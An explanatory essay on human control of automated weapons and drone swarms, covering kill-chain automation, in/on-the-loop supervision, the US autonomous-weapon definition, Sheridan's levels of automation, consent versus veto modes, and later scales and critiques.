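# Human-centred AI and meaningful human control of autonomous weapons and swarms

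## Automated weapons and the people who operate them

In an automated weapon, a machine does part of the work of an attack, such as searching for targets, identifying them, choosing when to fire, or steering a missile to its target. Such weapons have existed for about eighty years. The German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres after launch, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Modern air-defence systems can shoot down incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such systems. Uncrewed aircraft have since become cheap and numerous. The United States is now planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and in December Vincent (2026) reported near-term deadlines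 for it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

This raises the question of whether a weapon can be highly automated and still be under a person's control. Diplomats and lawyers call this the question of meaningful human control. Engineers came to it earlier, through work on civilian machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Verplank set out a ten-level scale of automation for underwater robots. It runs from a person doing everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who calls his programme human-centred AI, argues that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control, and that a good design can have a great deal of both.

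### Automation and autonomy

Automating a task means handing it to a machine. The machine has autonomy in that task if it can perform it without further human input once someone has switched it on. Anti-lock brakes have autonomy in this sense, and so does the system on some military jets that takes over the controls when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground.

Many writers reserve the word "autonomous" for more complex machines. Some call a device "automatic" if it has a simple mechanical response (a toaster, a trip wire), "automated" if it follows more elaborate rules (a programmable thermostat), and "autonomous" only if nobody can predict its behaviour by inspecting its code. Scharre and Horowitz point out that these categories have no clear boundaries. Complexity is also a poor guide to what matters about a weapon. A land mine is roughly as simple as a toaster, and both run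 without a person once someone has set them, but they perform different tasks. Calling a whole machine autonomous therefore means little. A self-driving car steers and brakes by itself, but the passenger still chooses where to go. Likewise, a weapon may navigate by itself but have no autonomy in choosing targets.

People or machines carry out an attack in five main steps: they find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack it, fire, and assess whether the attack worked. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. In the U.S. Air Force's *Winning The Counterland Battle By Enabling Sensor-to-shooter Automation*, it runs from the first detection of an enemy system to the desired level of destruction. Each step contains smaller tasks that machines can take over separately, such as tracking a target, ranking targets by urgency, and homing in on one.

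Much of an attack can already be automated even when a person makes the decision, as when a fighter pilot attacks an aircraft beyond visual range. The radar and its computer find the other aircraft. The pilot has no view or image of it, only data on its altitude, its speed and whether it answers an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer. The pilot uses these data to judge whether to attack. The missile may then fly to a point in the sky, switch on its own sensor and home in on whatever it finds there that fits, so the pilot has to launch it so that only the intended aircraft will be in its view. The pilot performs only one of the five steps almost alone, using information that a machine has prepared.

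### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A person sets goals, a machine carries them out, and the person monitors the machine and intervenes when necessary. Cruise control is a simple example. The driver sets a speed, and the car holds it by frequently adjusting the throttle while the driver watches the road, changes the setting when the speed limit changes, and brakes if a child runs out. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) credits the term to Sheridan and places supervisory control between fully manual and fully automatic control.

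Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes an experimental robot arm in which the person handled the high-level functions connected with the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine did the well-defined subtasks. This division of labour is harder to maintain in war because the enemy is trying to be unpredictable. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), which summarises a workshop of engineers and psychologists, gives this as the reason military robots need people in control when a robot working only against nature might not. The workshop also covered the case for more autonomy, which lets one person direct several vehicles, cuts the supervisor's workload and reduces the data that a radio link has to carry.

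### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe a person's role as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", where the loop is the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. A person is in the loop if the machine stops and waits for their input before continuing. A person is on the loop if the machine can continue alone while they watch and can stop it. People are out of the loop if the machine runs alone and nobody can intervene.

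Phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" indicate whether a weapon needs a person's approval before it fires, but not what that person knows or how much time there is. More than one can apply to the same weapon. The roboticist Ryan Gariepy gave the example of the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends a ship at short range, in *Disarmament in Times of War* (2024), an interview for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation (FES). The crew are in the loop because they switch the gun on and off, and on the loop because they observe it while it works, but they have no control over any particular shell.

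The most obvious difficulty is time. Armies and navies let defensive weapons fire without approval because an incoming missile may arrive before a person can respond, and for the same reason the person on the loop may be unable to prevent a wrong shot. Scharre and Horowitz concede this, but note that the supervisor can stop the system from firing again. The pressure is growing with the number of cheap drones. *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (Defense One, 2025) reports a US general saying that his forces would have to push the boundaries of letting weapons fire without approval. Another difficulty is attention. Gariepy recalls a self-driving car's safety driver, whose job was to sit and monitor the car for hours. The driver was not watching at a critical moment, and the car killed someone crossing the road.

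Operators' knowledge of the system also matters. Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 soldiers who operated the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles or trained and evaluated the crews, and asked them to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on his more than 35 years as an army psychologist working on the same system. In his experience, officials have been content to declare a weapon under "positive human control" when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console, and an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system reaches the field.

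*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) concludes that the idea of a human in or on the loop has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex. That goes somewhat too far, because the two phrases still distinguish a weapon that waits for an order to fire from one that operates until ordered to stop. But people in public debate often treat "a human in the loop" as a guarantee, which it is not. It is not a legal guarantee in the United States either. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) reminds officials and commentators that US military policy does not require a human in the loop.

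### Four kinds of system

**A remotely piloted aircraft**, such as the American Reaper, is an uncrewed aircraft that a person flies or directs from elsewhere. Its cameras and other sensors collect images, but the crew on the ground search them, identify the target, decide whether to attack (often with a commander's approval) and release the weapon. A guided missile or bomb then steers itself to the chosen target or point, and the crew check the result through the aircraft's camera. This is the least automated of the four, though some automation is unavoidable. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, written for a NATO task group, explain that the delay in the radio link can be too long for a person to make the fast, small corrections that keep a vehicle stable, so onboard guidance has to make them. They add that the operator has only a narrow view of the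 scene and, if the link fails, cannot notice or react to unexpected events.

An air-defence missile battery such as Patriot consists of a radar, launchers and a control station. Of the three soldiers who staff the station, an officer and an assistant supervise the engagement and the third handles communications. In both semi-automatic and automatic modes, the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it, and the crew add information from outside the system and apply the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode the missile steers itself, and the operator can still abort it in flight. The crew then judge from their displays whether the threat has gone.

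According to Hawley, engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, and the army at first told units not to use the mode. Units later faced short-range ballistic missiles, which fly too fast for a person to take each step, and crews switched the mode on in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley criticises it as nearly all-or-nothing because the crew have few points at which they can influence what it does once it is running. Patriot is one of many air-defence systems with automated features. Watts and Bode (2021) list those of 28 systems in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue*.

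**A loitering munition** is an uncrewed aircraft that waits over an area and strikes by flying into its target. The Israeli Harpy, for example, attacks radars. A person decides to launch it and chooses the area and the class of target. The Harpy then finds a radar, checks the signal against its stored criteria, and dives. The person does not know which radar it will hit, and any assessment of the strike has to come from other sensors because the munition destroys itself. It differs from an ordinary homing missile mainly in endurance. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with HARM, an American anti-radar missile. HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot who fires it without a particular radar in mind wastes it. The Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours, long enough to search for a target. This moves the choice of the particular target from the person to the machine, without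 requiring a more sophisticated sensor.

Other loitering munitions leave that choice with the operator. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive. By contrast, Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as able to find, select and attack targets with no operator involved.

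A **swarm** is a group of vehicles that coordinate by local rules and that a person directs as a group. The operator gives the group a task, an area and limits. The vehicles divide up the search, recognise and track possible targets, share what they find, and can assess what is left after a strike. Who decides to fire depends on how the user sets up the swarm. The US company Anduril sells Altius drones that can hunt together under one operator, and has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort. Just Security interprets this to mean that the drone could carry out the whole sequence itself but in practice waited for the operator's consent.

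### What counts as an autonomous weapon

There is no universally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the most cited definition is American. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. "Select" means determining which individual target or particular group of targets to attack, and "engage" means attacking. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new version drops the word "human", though it still defines an operator as a person.

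A weapon does not escape the definition because somebody can override it. If the operator can step in but need not, the Department of Defense calls it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If it is intended to attack only what an operator has selected, it is semi-autonomous, however much automation goes into tracking, timing and homing. Applied to the four kinds of system, the test gives different answers for different modes:

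| System and mode | Who selects the target | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted aircraft | The crew | No |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | The crew, who must authorise each engagement | No |
| Patriot, automatic | The system, unless the crew halt it | Yes, operator-supervised |
| Loitering munition, early Switchblade 600 | The operator | No |
| Loitering munition, Harpy | The munition | Yes, with no supervision |
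| Swarm, operator approves each target | The operator | No |
| Swarm, operator can only halt it | The vehicles | Yes, operator-supervised |

The table sorts modes of use, but the Department of Defense considers the whole system for official approval. A system with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous even if its crew never switch between them. This is sensible because switching may take only a second, but it means the category alone does not show how a unit is using its weapon on a given day.

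The boundary is harder to draw for groups of targets. A weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group" for it to attack, such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, is too broad. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then searches the area for them one by one, a person has selected the formation, but no person has judged whether a given tank was part of it.

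## Sheridan's levels of automation and the four stages

In the 1970s divers did much of the skilled work on the seabed, but they were reaching the limit of safe working depth. The alternative was a teleoperator, a remotely controlled machine with cameras, an arm and some means of moving. Teleoperators could go deeper, but their cameras showed little in cloudy water, their arms were clumsier than hands, and signal delays made them awkward to steer. Between March 1977 and June 1978, Sheridan's laboratory at MIT studied how computers could help. Sheridan and Verplank's resulting 188-page report covered topics from propulsion to programming languages for robot arms, and the ten levels of automation took up one three-page table. The Office of Naval Research funded the work, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory that was developing an arm for a submersible.

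Sheridan and Verplank saw two obstacles to automating undersea work completely. Many of the jobs are different each time, so a machine that repeats fixed movements can't do them. A robot that worked out each job for itself could, but nobody yet knew how to build one, and unreliable equipment is very costly underwater. They therefore favoured adding modest computer help to a machine that a person still operated, and leaving at least the planning and higher-level decisions to that person. They expected the operator to remain important as computers improved. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) quotes their prediction that computers would replace some human functions but place greater demands on others.

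One program from the same laboratory, an example of this modest help, took a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position, and entered a short list of commands: grip, turn half a circle, pull. If the arm met more than a set amount of resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm moved back, opened its grip and started again. After saving the list, the operator could run it with one button. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick, or halt the arm with a stop button.

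### The ten levels

Engineers already divided work between people and machines by asking which was better at each task. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what each did better, with improvising and exercising judgment assigned to people, and responding quickly and applying force smoothly assigned to machines. Such a list gives each task to one or the other. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

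The title of their table limits it to "a single elemental decisive step", so a level describes how a person and a computer divide one decision, such as whether to close a valve, rather than how automated a whole machine is.

Most people know the scale from a shorter version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) give the older wording in *Human control of AI systems*. In paraphrase, the two versions compare as follows:

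| Level | 1978 version | 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out | The person makes every decision and takes every action without help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore | The computer narrows the options to a few |
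| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person chooses whether to do it | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The same |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and reports what it did | The same |
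| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The same |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to report | The computer reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and decides whether to report | The computer decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The two versions differ most at levels 1, 6 and 10. In the 1978 version, a computer carried out the person's decisions even at level 1, as one would expect in a study of remotely controlled robotic arms. In the 2000 version, the computer gives no help at that level. At level 10, the computer in the 1978 version might still tell the person what it had done, whereas in the 2000 version it ignores the person.

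The change at level 6 matters most for weapons. The 1978 description requires "plenty of time" to stop the action, so a system doesn't meet it if people can't realistically intervene, even if it has a stop button. The 2000 wording requires only some period for a veto, which could be as short as two seconds.

The shorter version also leaves out much of the original table's detail. Sheridan and Verplank set the person's functions beside the computer's, with arrows showing which depended on which. The functions included requesting options and selecting, approving, starting and reporting on an action. Johnson and colleagues observe that the table clearly showed two parties were involved, while the short list describes only what the computer does.

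### From approval to veto

At level 5, called management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. At level 6, called management by exception, the machine acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. The operator may have the same screen, recommendation and two buttons at both levels, but if they press neither button, the machine does not act at level 5 and does act at level 6 once the time runs out.

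For example, when a software update requires a restart, a computer at level 5 asks for permission and waits for an answer. At level 6, it displays a message that it will restart in ten minutes, and does so unless someone postpones it. If the user is away at lunch, the computer restarts only at level 6.

An operator may be silent because they agree, are still thinking, are dealing with something else, have not noticed the message, or have lost the connection. Whatever the reason, silence prevents the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6. A distracted or overloaded operator will therefore miss opportunities to act at level 5, and at level 6 will let through actions they would have stopped.

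It also puts the operator under a deadline. A veto works only if

time to notice + time to judge + time to send the veto < time allowed.

If any of the terms on the left grows, because the picture is unclear or the radio link is slow, the veto may come too late. A slow answer at level 5 can also do harm, since a target may escape or a fault may get worse, but the machine still does not act without approval. Level 6 also depends on somebody watching while the computer works. Johnson and colleagues point out that the 1978 table lists no function for stopping an action, although level 6 needs one.

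Level 6 can be safer than level 5 when doing nothing is dangerous, as when a missile is approaching a ship, because a level 5 system waits for approval even if the operator is absent. Level 6 can also reduce the operator's work, because they need to respond only to the proposals they disagree with. Level 5 adds no safeguard over level 6 if the operator approves every proposal without looking. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differ in the same way as levels 5 and 6.

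### Four stages, each with its own level

A computer can help with a decision without making any part of it. It can gather the facts beforehand, or carry out the choice afterwards. A single number for the decision leaves this out, so Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four stages that designers can automate separately:

- **Acquiring information**, as when a camera scans an area and follows whatever moves.
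- **Analysing information**, as when a computer predicts from an aircraft's course and speed where it will be in five minutes.
- **Choosing an action**, which is what most of the ten levels describe.
- **Carrying out the action**, as when an autopilot flies a turn that the pilot has selected.

Each stage can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. A car's navigation system, for example, automatically finds the car's position and calculates the likely delays on each road, so the first two stages are highly automated. It then offers three routes, which puts the choice of action at level 3 in the 2000 wording. The driver steers, so the last stage is manual. Describing the whole arrangement as "level 3" would leave out most of what the computer does.

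The stages correspond closely to the steps of an attack. Finding a target is acquisition, identifying it is analysis, deciding whether to attack is the third stage, and firing is the fourth. Assessing the result starts the cycle again with new information.

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a procedure for choosing the levels. The designer takes one stage, picks a provisional level, and asks what it would do to the person who has to work with it. There are four things to check:

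- **Workload.** Automation is supposed to reduce it, but a system that is hard to set up or needs constant attention can add to it, often when the operator is busiest.
- **Situation awareness**, meaning the operator's knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People tend to keep less track of changes that a machine is making than of changes they make themselves.
- **Complacency**, or failing to check a machine because it usually works. This is most dangerous with a machine that is very reliable but not perfect, because its rare errors come when nobody is looking for them.
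- **Loss of skill.** A person who no longer makes a certain kind of decision gets worse at it, and may then have to make one when the machine fails.

If a level does badly on these checks, the designer changes it and checks again. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of an error would be, and may change the level again. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* summarises this procedure and describes repeating it for each of the four stages.

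Unusually, the model puts the effects on the operator before the reliability of the machine, because a reliable machine can still leave a person unable to step in. The checks can also conflict. More automation may relieve an overloaded operator but leave them knowing less about the situation, and the model has no formula for weighing one effect against the other.

For high-risk decisions, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend keeping automation of the third stage fairly low. In their main example, air traffic control, they accept heavy automation of information gathering and analysis, provided that the automation is reliable. But unless the risk is low, the computer should go no further than level 4, where it suggests an option to the controller.

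They made an exception for decisions that a person has no time to make. One of their examples was the fighter-jet system that pulls up to avoid the ground. The exception is harder to apply to weapons, because an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm, whereas an unnecessary missile launch may kill people. That risk is still a reason not to automate the decision to launch, even when time is short.

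### An illustration: one loitering munition at two levels

Suppose an army has a loitering munition with the settings below. The weapon and all the numbers are imaginary. Only the choice of action has a number on the ten-level scale, because the model describes the other stages simply as more or less automated.

| Stage | What the munition does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Searches an area that the commander has set, pointing its own camera | High |
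| Analysing information | Picks out vehicles and labels those that look military | High |
| Choosing an action | Proposes one vehicle to attack, and waits for the operator's approval | 5 |
| Carrying out the action | Dives and steers itself to the vehicle | High |

The operator receives a picture of the vehicle with its label and location, and needs 12 seconds to compare it with a map of friendly troops and civilian sites. Suppose the army raises only the choice of action from level 5 to level 6, leaving the camera, software, warhead and operator's screen the same. The munition will then attack 20 seconds after proposing an attack unless the operator vetoes it.

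With one munition in the air, the change from level 5 to level 6 may matter little, because the operator needs 12 seconds to check a proposal and has 20 seconds to veto it. If two munitions make proposals at the same moment, however, the operator finishes checking the first after 12 seconds and the second after 24. By then the second munition has been diving for four seconds at level 6, while at level 5 it would still be circling.

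If the enemy jams the radio link, a level 5 munition can't receive approval and doesn't attack, while a level 6 munition can't receive a veto and attacks anyway. Designers could make the level 6 munition abandon an attack when it loses the link, but the army would then lose one of the main advantages of a weapon that doesn't need approval.

Suppose that over many attacks the munitions make 1,000 proposals, 900 correct and 100 mistaken. The operator answers 70% of each kind in time. Of those, the operator approves all the correct proposals and rejects 90% of the mistaken ones.

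| | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attacks | 630 | 900 |
| Mistaken attacks | 7 | 37 |

The difference comes entirely from the 300 proposals that the operator did not answer in time. None of them leads to an attack at level 5, but all of them do at level 6, which adds 270 correct attacks and 30 mistaken ones. The army hits far more of its targets at level 6, but it also makes about five times as many mistaken attacks. If the operator answered every proposal in time, both levels would produce 900 correct attacks and 10 mistaken ones. So the harm done by moving to level 6 depends heavily on how often operators fail to answer in time, and the level of automation is not a measure of that.

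Moving from level 5 to level 6 also makes the operator's part in each decision unclear. At level 5, every attack has a recorded approval, and an investigator can ask the operator why they gave it. At level 6, the record may show only that nobody pressed the veto button, which could mean the operator agreed, was too slow, or never looked. The munition also counts as an autonomous weapon under the American definition at level 6.

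Level 5 is one level above what Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for high-risk decisions, since the munition carries out its own proposal once the operator approves. The operator also sees only the vehicles that the software has picked out and may have no other way to check their labels, so lowering the level of automation in the third stage does not restore control that the operator lost in the first two.

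### How people came to use the scale

Neither the levels nor the four stages show an army how much automation to choose. Tsamados and colleagues complain that the levels lack proper guidance on how to apply them in different settings, and write that even the scale's original authors no longer favour it. Sheridan writes in his later book that the scale in the 1978 report was never intended as a guide to design.

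People have continued to use the scale anyway. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) sorted data-analysis programs by the ten levels and found only five in use. At the highest of these five, the program acts and then informs the user. Military engineers adapted the scale for aircraft and weapons, often applying it to much more than a single decision. Sheridan (2000) had already remarked in *Function allocation* that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

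## Levels of automation applied to uncrewed aircraft and weapons

A laboratory that funds an uncrewed aircraft usually wants a rating for the whole machine, so that it can compare aircraft and set a target for the next one. Sheridan's ten levels don't provide this, because each level applies to a single decision. In the early 2000s engineers wrote new scales that kept the numbered levels, but the numbers did not always measure how much control a person had.

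### Three scales for aircraft and other vehicles

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory published eleven "autonomous control levels" in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). At level 0 a person flies the aircraft remotely. At level 1 the aircraft carries out a plan loaded before take-off, at level 3 it can respond to faults and unexpected events in flight, at level 5 it can coordinate with other aircraft, and at level 10 it is fully autonomous. *The Autonomy Question*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the laboratory as explaining that its engineers were designing algorithms "to replace pilot decision functions", so they looked for a measure in research on people. They chose the OODA loop, a military description of decision-making as observing, orienting, deciding and acting. For each level, the scale lists what the aircraft must be able to do under these four headings, which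 are close to Parasuraman's four stages.

Clough's levels measure what an aircraft is able to do, not what it is permitted to do. A level 5 aircraft may be able to divide up targets with its neighbours but still need permission before attacking one. The US Air Force has planned this arrangement for its "autonomous teaming aircraft", which fly alongside crewed fighters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they would fly and manoeuvre with varying independence, but a human flight lead or mission commander would have to consent to any use of weapons.

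Young (2007) reports that Clough's levels had become more widely accepted than other measures, although a NASA programme for high-altitude science aircraft found them too numerous and too finely graded. Clough did not think a higher level was always better. Draper and colleagues quote his remark that the best method depends on the task. They recommend high automation for rigid tasks and advise against it for command decisions, because programmers fix a decision aid's rules in advance and cannot foresee every circumstance.

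The working group behind Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) chose to measure a vehicle's autonomy by the complexity of its task, the difficulty of its environment, and its interaction with people (Huang, 2004). Rating vehicles by independence alone would be unfair, because a robot that crosses an empty car park without help has arguably achieved less than one that crosses a forest and asks for help twice. NIST, the US standards institute that ran the project, proposed that a vehicle at the highest level should adapt to extreme terrain and climate, build the most detailed map its mission needs, and operate without a communications link to its operator.

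ALFUS gives a fuller description than a single number, but ranking vehicles still requires deciding how to weight its three measures. It also gives higher scores to systems that depend less on people. A loitering munition that stopped asking for approval would score higher even if its software were no better at recognising targets, so a high score is no reason to supervise a weapon less.

The British scheme PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) measures permission. It came from research on a computer assistant for fast-jet pilots, and has six levels:

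| PACT level | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, under command | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, at call | Advise when asked | Asks for advice and decides |
| 2, advisory | Offer advice unasked | Accepts or rejects the advice |
| 3, in support | Advise, and act if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4, direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes the action | Revokes actions |
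| 5, automatic | Act | Monitors and can interrupt |

Under PACT, the pilot sets a level of automation for each task. A pilot might leave the release of decoy flares at level 5, take advice on the route at level 2, and keep the release of weapons at level 0. Levels 3 and 4 are management by consent and management by exception. The pilot can interrupt even at level 5, so PACT has no equivalent of the top of Sheridan's scale, where the computer ignores the person. Of the three schemes, PACT is the closest to Sheridan's original idea because each number applies to one task.

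### Sharkey's five levels for attacks

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, adapted Sheridan's idea for diplomats who were discussing limits on autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, reduces the scale to five levels and gives a verdict on each:

| Level | How the attack starts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target and then starts the attack | Ideal |
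| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable on conditions |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable |

The verdicts rest on a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think fast, they suppress doubt, invent intentions, favour whatever somebody suggests, and overlook missing evidence. In Sharkey's examples, an observer sees people loading rakes onto a truck and mistakes the rakes for rifles, or thinks a man firing a gun is hostile until the observer notices the wolf hunting his goats. Deliberation can correct such mistakes, but it needs time and attention, and stress easily disrupts it.

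Level 1 is ideal because the person knows the situation around the target, takes an active part in the attack, and has time to consider whether the attack is necessary and what else it may hit. The person must also be able to notice changes since the attack was planned, and to suspend or abort it quickly. Level 2 is acceptable if the person deliberates about each possible target. Sharkey warns that a ranked list is especially risky, since a hurried operator will tend to take whatever is at the top.

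Level 3 is management by consent, which American policy does not count as autonomous. Sharkey rejects it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking it oneself. The evidence is an experiment by Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate.

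That experiment shows a danger at level 3, but it doesn't justify drawing the line between levels 2 and 3. A list of targets can produce the same bias, as Sharkey says, yet level 2 counts as acceptable if the operator has enough time and attention. It isn't clear why the same condition couldn't make level 3 acceptable. The best answer is probably that choosing from a list forces some comparison, whereas approving a single proposal takes no thought, but this is a difference of degree. Level 1 is no guarantee either, because the person may still depend on data that a machine has prepared.

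At level 4 the operator is also under time pressure. Sharkey objects too that a weapon that attacks unless somebody intervenes works against the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. Level 5 fails because no person takes part in selecting the target or using force. Unlike Parasuraman and colleagues, Sharkey makes no exception for decisions that a person has no time to make, so the guidelines would rule out Patriot's automatic mode.

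Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels in a set of "if-then" rules, rather than giving one verdict for every weapon. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part states what sharing of control the law should require for that use. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea could therefore face a different requirement from a munition that searches a town. The rules are difficult to write, but a level is easier to defend as a requirement for a particular use than as a general description of a weapon.

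### Consent, exception and manual control in experiments

In 2002, Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper published one of the first direct comparisons of management by consent and management by exception for uncrewed aircraft. Twelve people acted as operators in a simulated search for targets. Each supervised one, two and four aircraft under manual control and under each of these two modes. The computer's recommendations were always correct for some participants and correct 95% of the time for the others. Nobody told the participants which group they were in.

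Management by consent had clear performance advantages over the other two arrangements. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that it also appeared to produce the best ratings for situation awareness and the most trust with up to four aircraft. When the automation was unreliable, operators trusted the system less as the number of aircraft grew. These results are evidence against the assumption that more automation always helps a busy operator. But the experiment had only twelve participants, divided between two levels of reliability, which is too few to establish how operators handle rare errors, and its simulated target search lacked the pressure of combat.

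Other experiments gave less favourable results for consent. Cummings and colleagues point out that an operator who must approve everything can become overloaded, and that in their own studies performance under consent could fall sharply as workload rose. In one of those studies, on scheduling tasks for several aircraft, exception improved performance. They still thought exception dangerous in military command, where situations are uncertain and operators may stop checking. Operators can also stop checking under consent. Dunlap and colleagues found that operators who could accept or reject plans for simulated combat aircraft got used to accepting proposals that were usually right. At higher levels of automation, the operators destroyed more non-targets.

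The Air Force continued this research with a simulator that let experimenters set a separate level of automation for each of an operator's tasks. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which participants chose routes for one or three aircraft. Participants took longer when automation was high because they had the extra task of checking whether the imperfect route planner was right.

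In another experiment, participants assigned new photography tasks to aircraft and then changed the aircraft's routes to fit. Each job could have low or high automation. Participants finished both jobs faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. A follow-up with a heavier workload gave a similar result, and Ruff and Calhoun suggest that participants with mixed levels sometimes acted on a wrong belief about what the computer was doing. This complicates any scheme that sets each task's level separately, including PACT, because the best level for a task may depend on the levels of the tasks around it.

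### The case against levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many studies of levels that the department had paid for. The board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, calls levels "unproductive" as the basis for a roadmap, meaning a plan to develop machines that reach one level after another.

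According to the task force, Sheridan's levels were meant to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but engineers misread them as steps of increasing technical difficulty. Engineers also assumed that a vehicle stays at one level, although an aircraft may hold its altitude unaided, propose a new route and wait for an order to fire at the same time. Roadmaps based on these assumptions led developers to concentrate on the machine's functions and neglect the displays that show people what it is doing. The armed services then needed extra staff to compensate.

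The task force proposed that designers consider the chain of command, changes over time and design trade-offs. The operator of a single vehicle, the leader of a team and the commander of a mission make different decisions and may need different help. The best division of work between people and machines during planning may be wrong during landing or after a sudden change of target. Design choices also involve trade-offs. For example, a program tuned to find the best plan for expected conditions may fail badly in unexpected ones.

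The task force thought the armed services made too little use of proven functions such as automatic landing and returning to base after losing contact, and that talk of levels of automation fed fears of uncontrolled machines. It reassured commanders that people supervise all systems to some degree. This is true of a Harpy only in the weak sense that somebody chose where to launch it. A scale that distinguishes between human approval, a human veto and no supervision is more informative here.

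*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) took up the Board's criticism. The myths are that autonomy is a single quantity, that levels of autonomy are a sound basis for roadmaps, that autonomy is a component one can add to a machine, that "autonomous systems" really are autonomous, that full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to work together, that machines simply replace or multiply human capability, and that full autonomy is always desirable.

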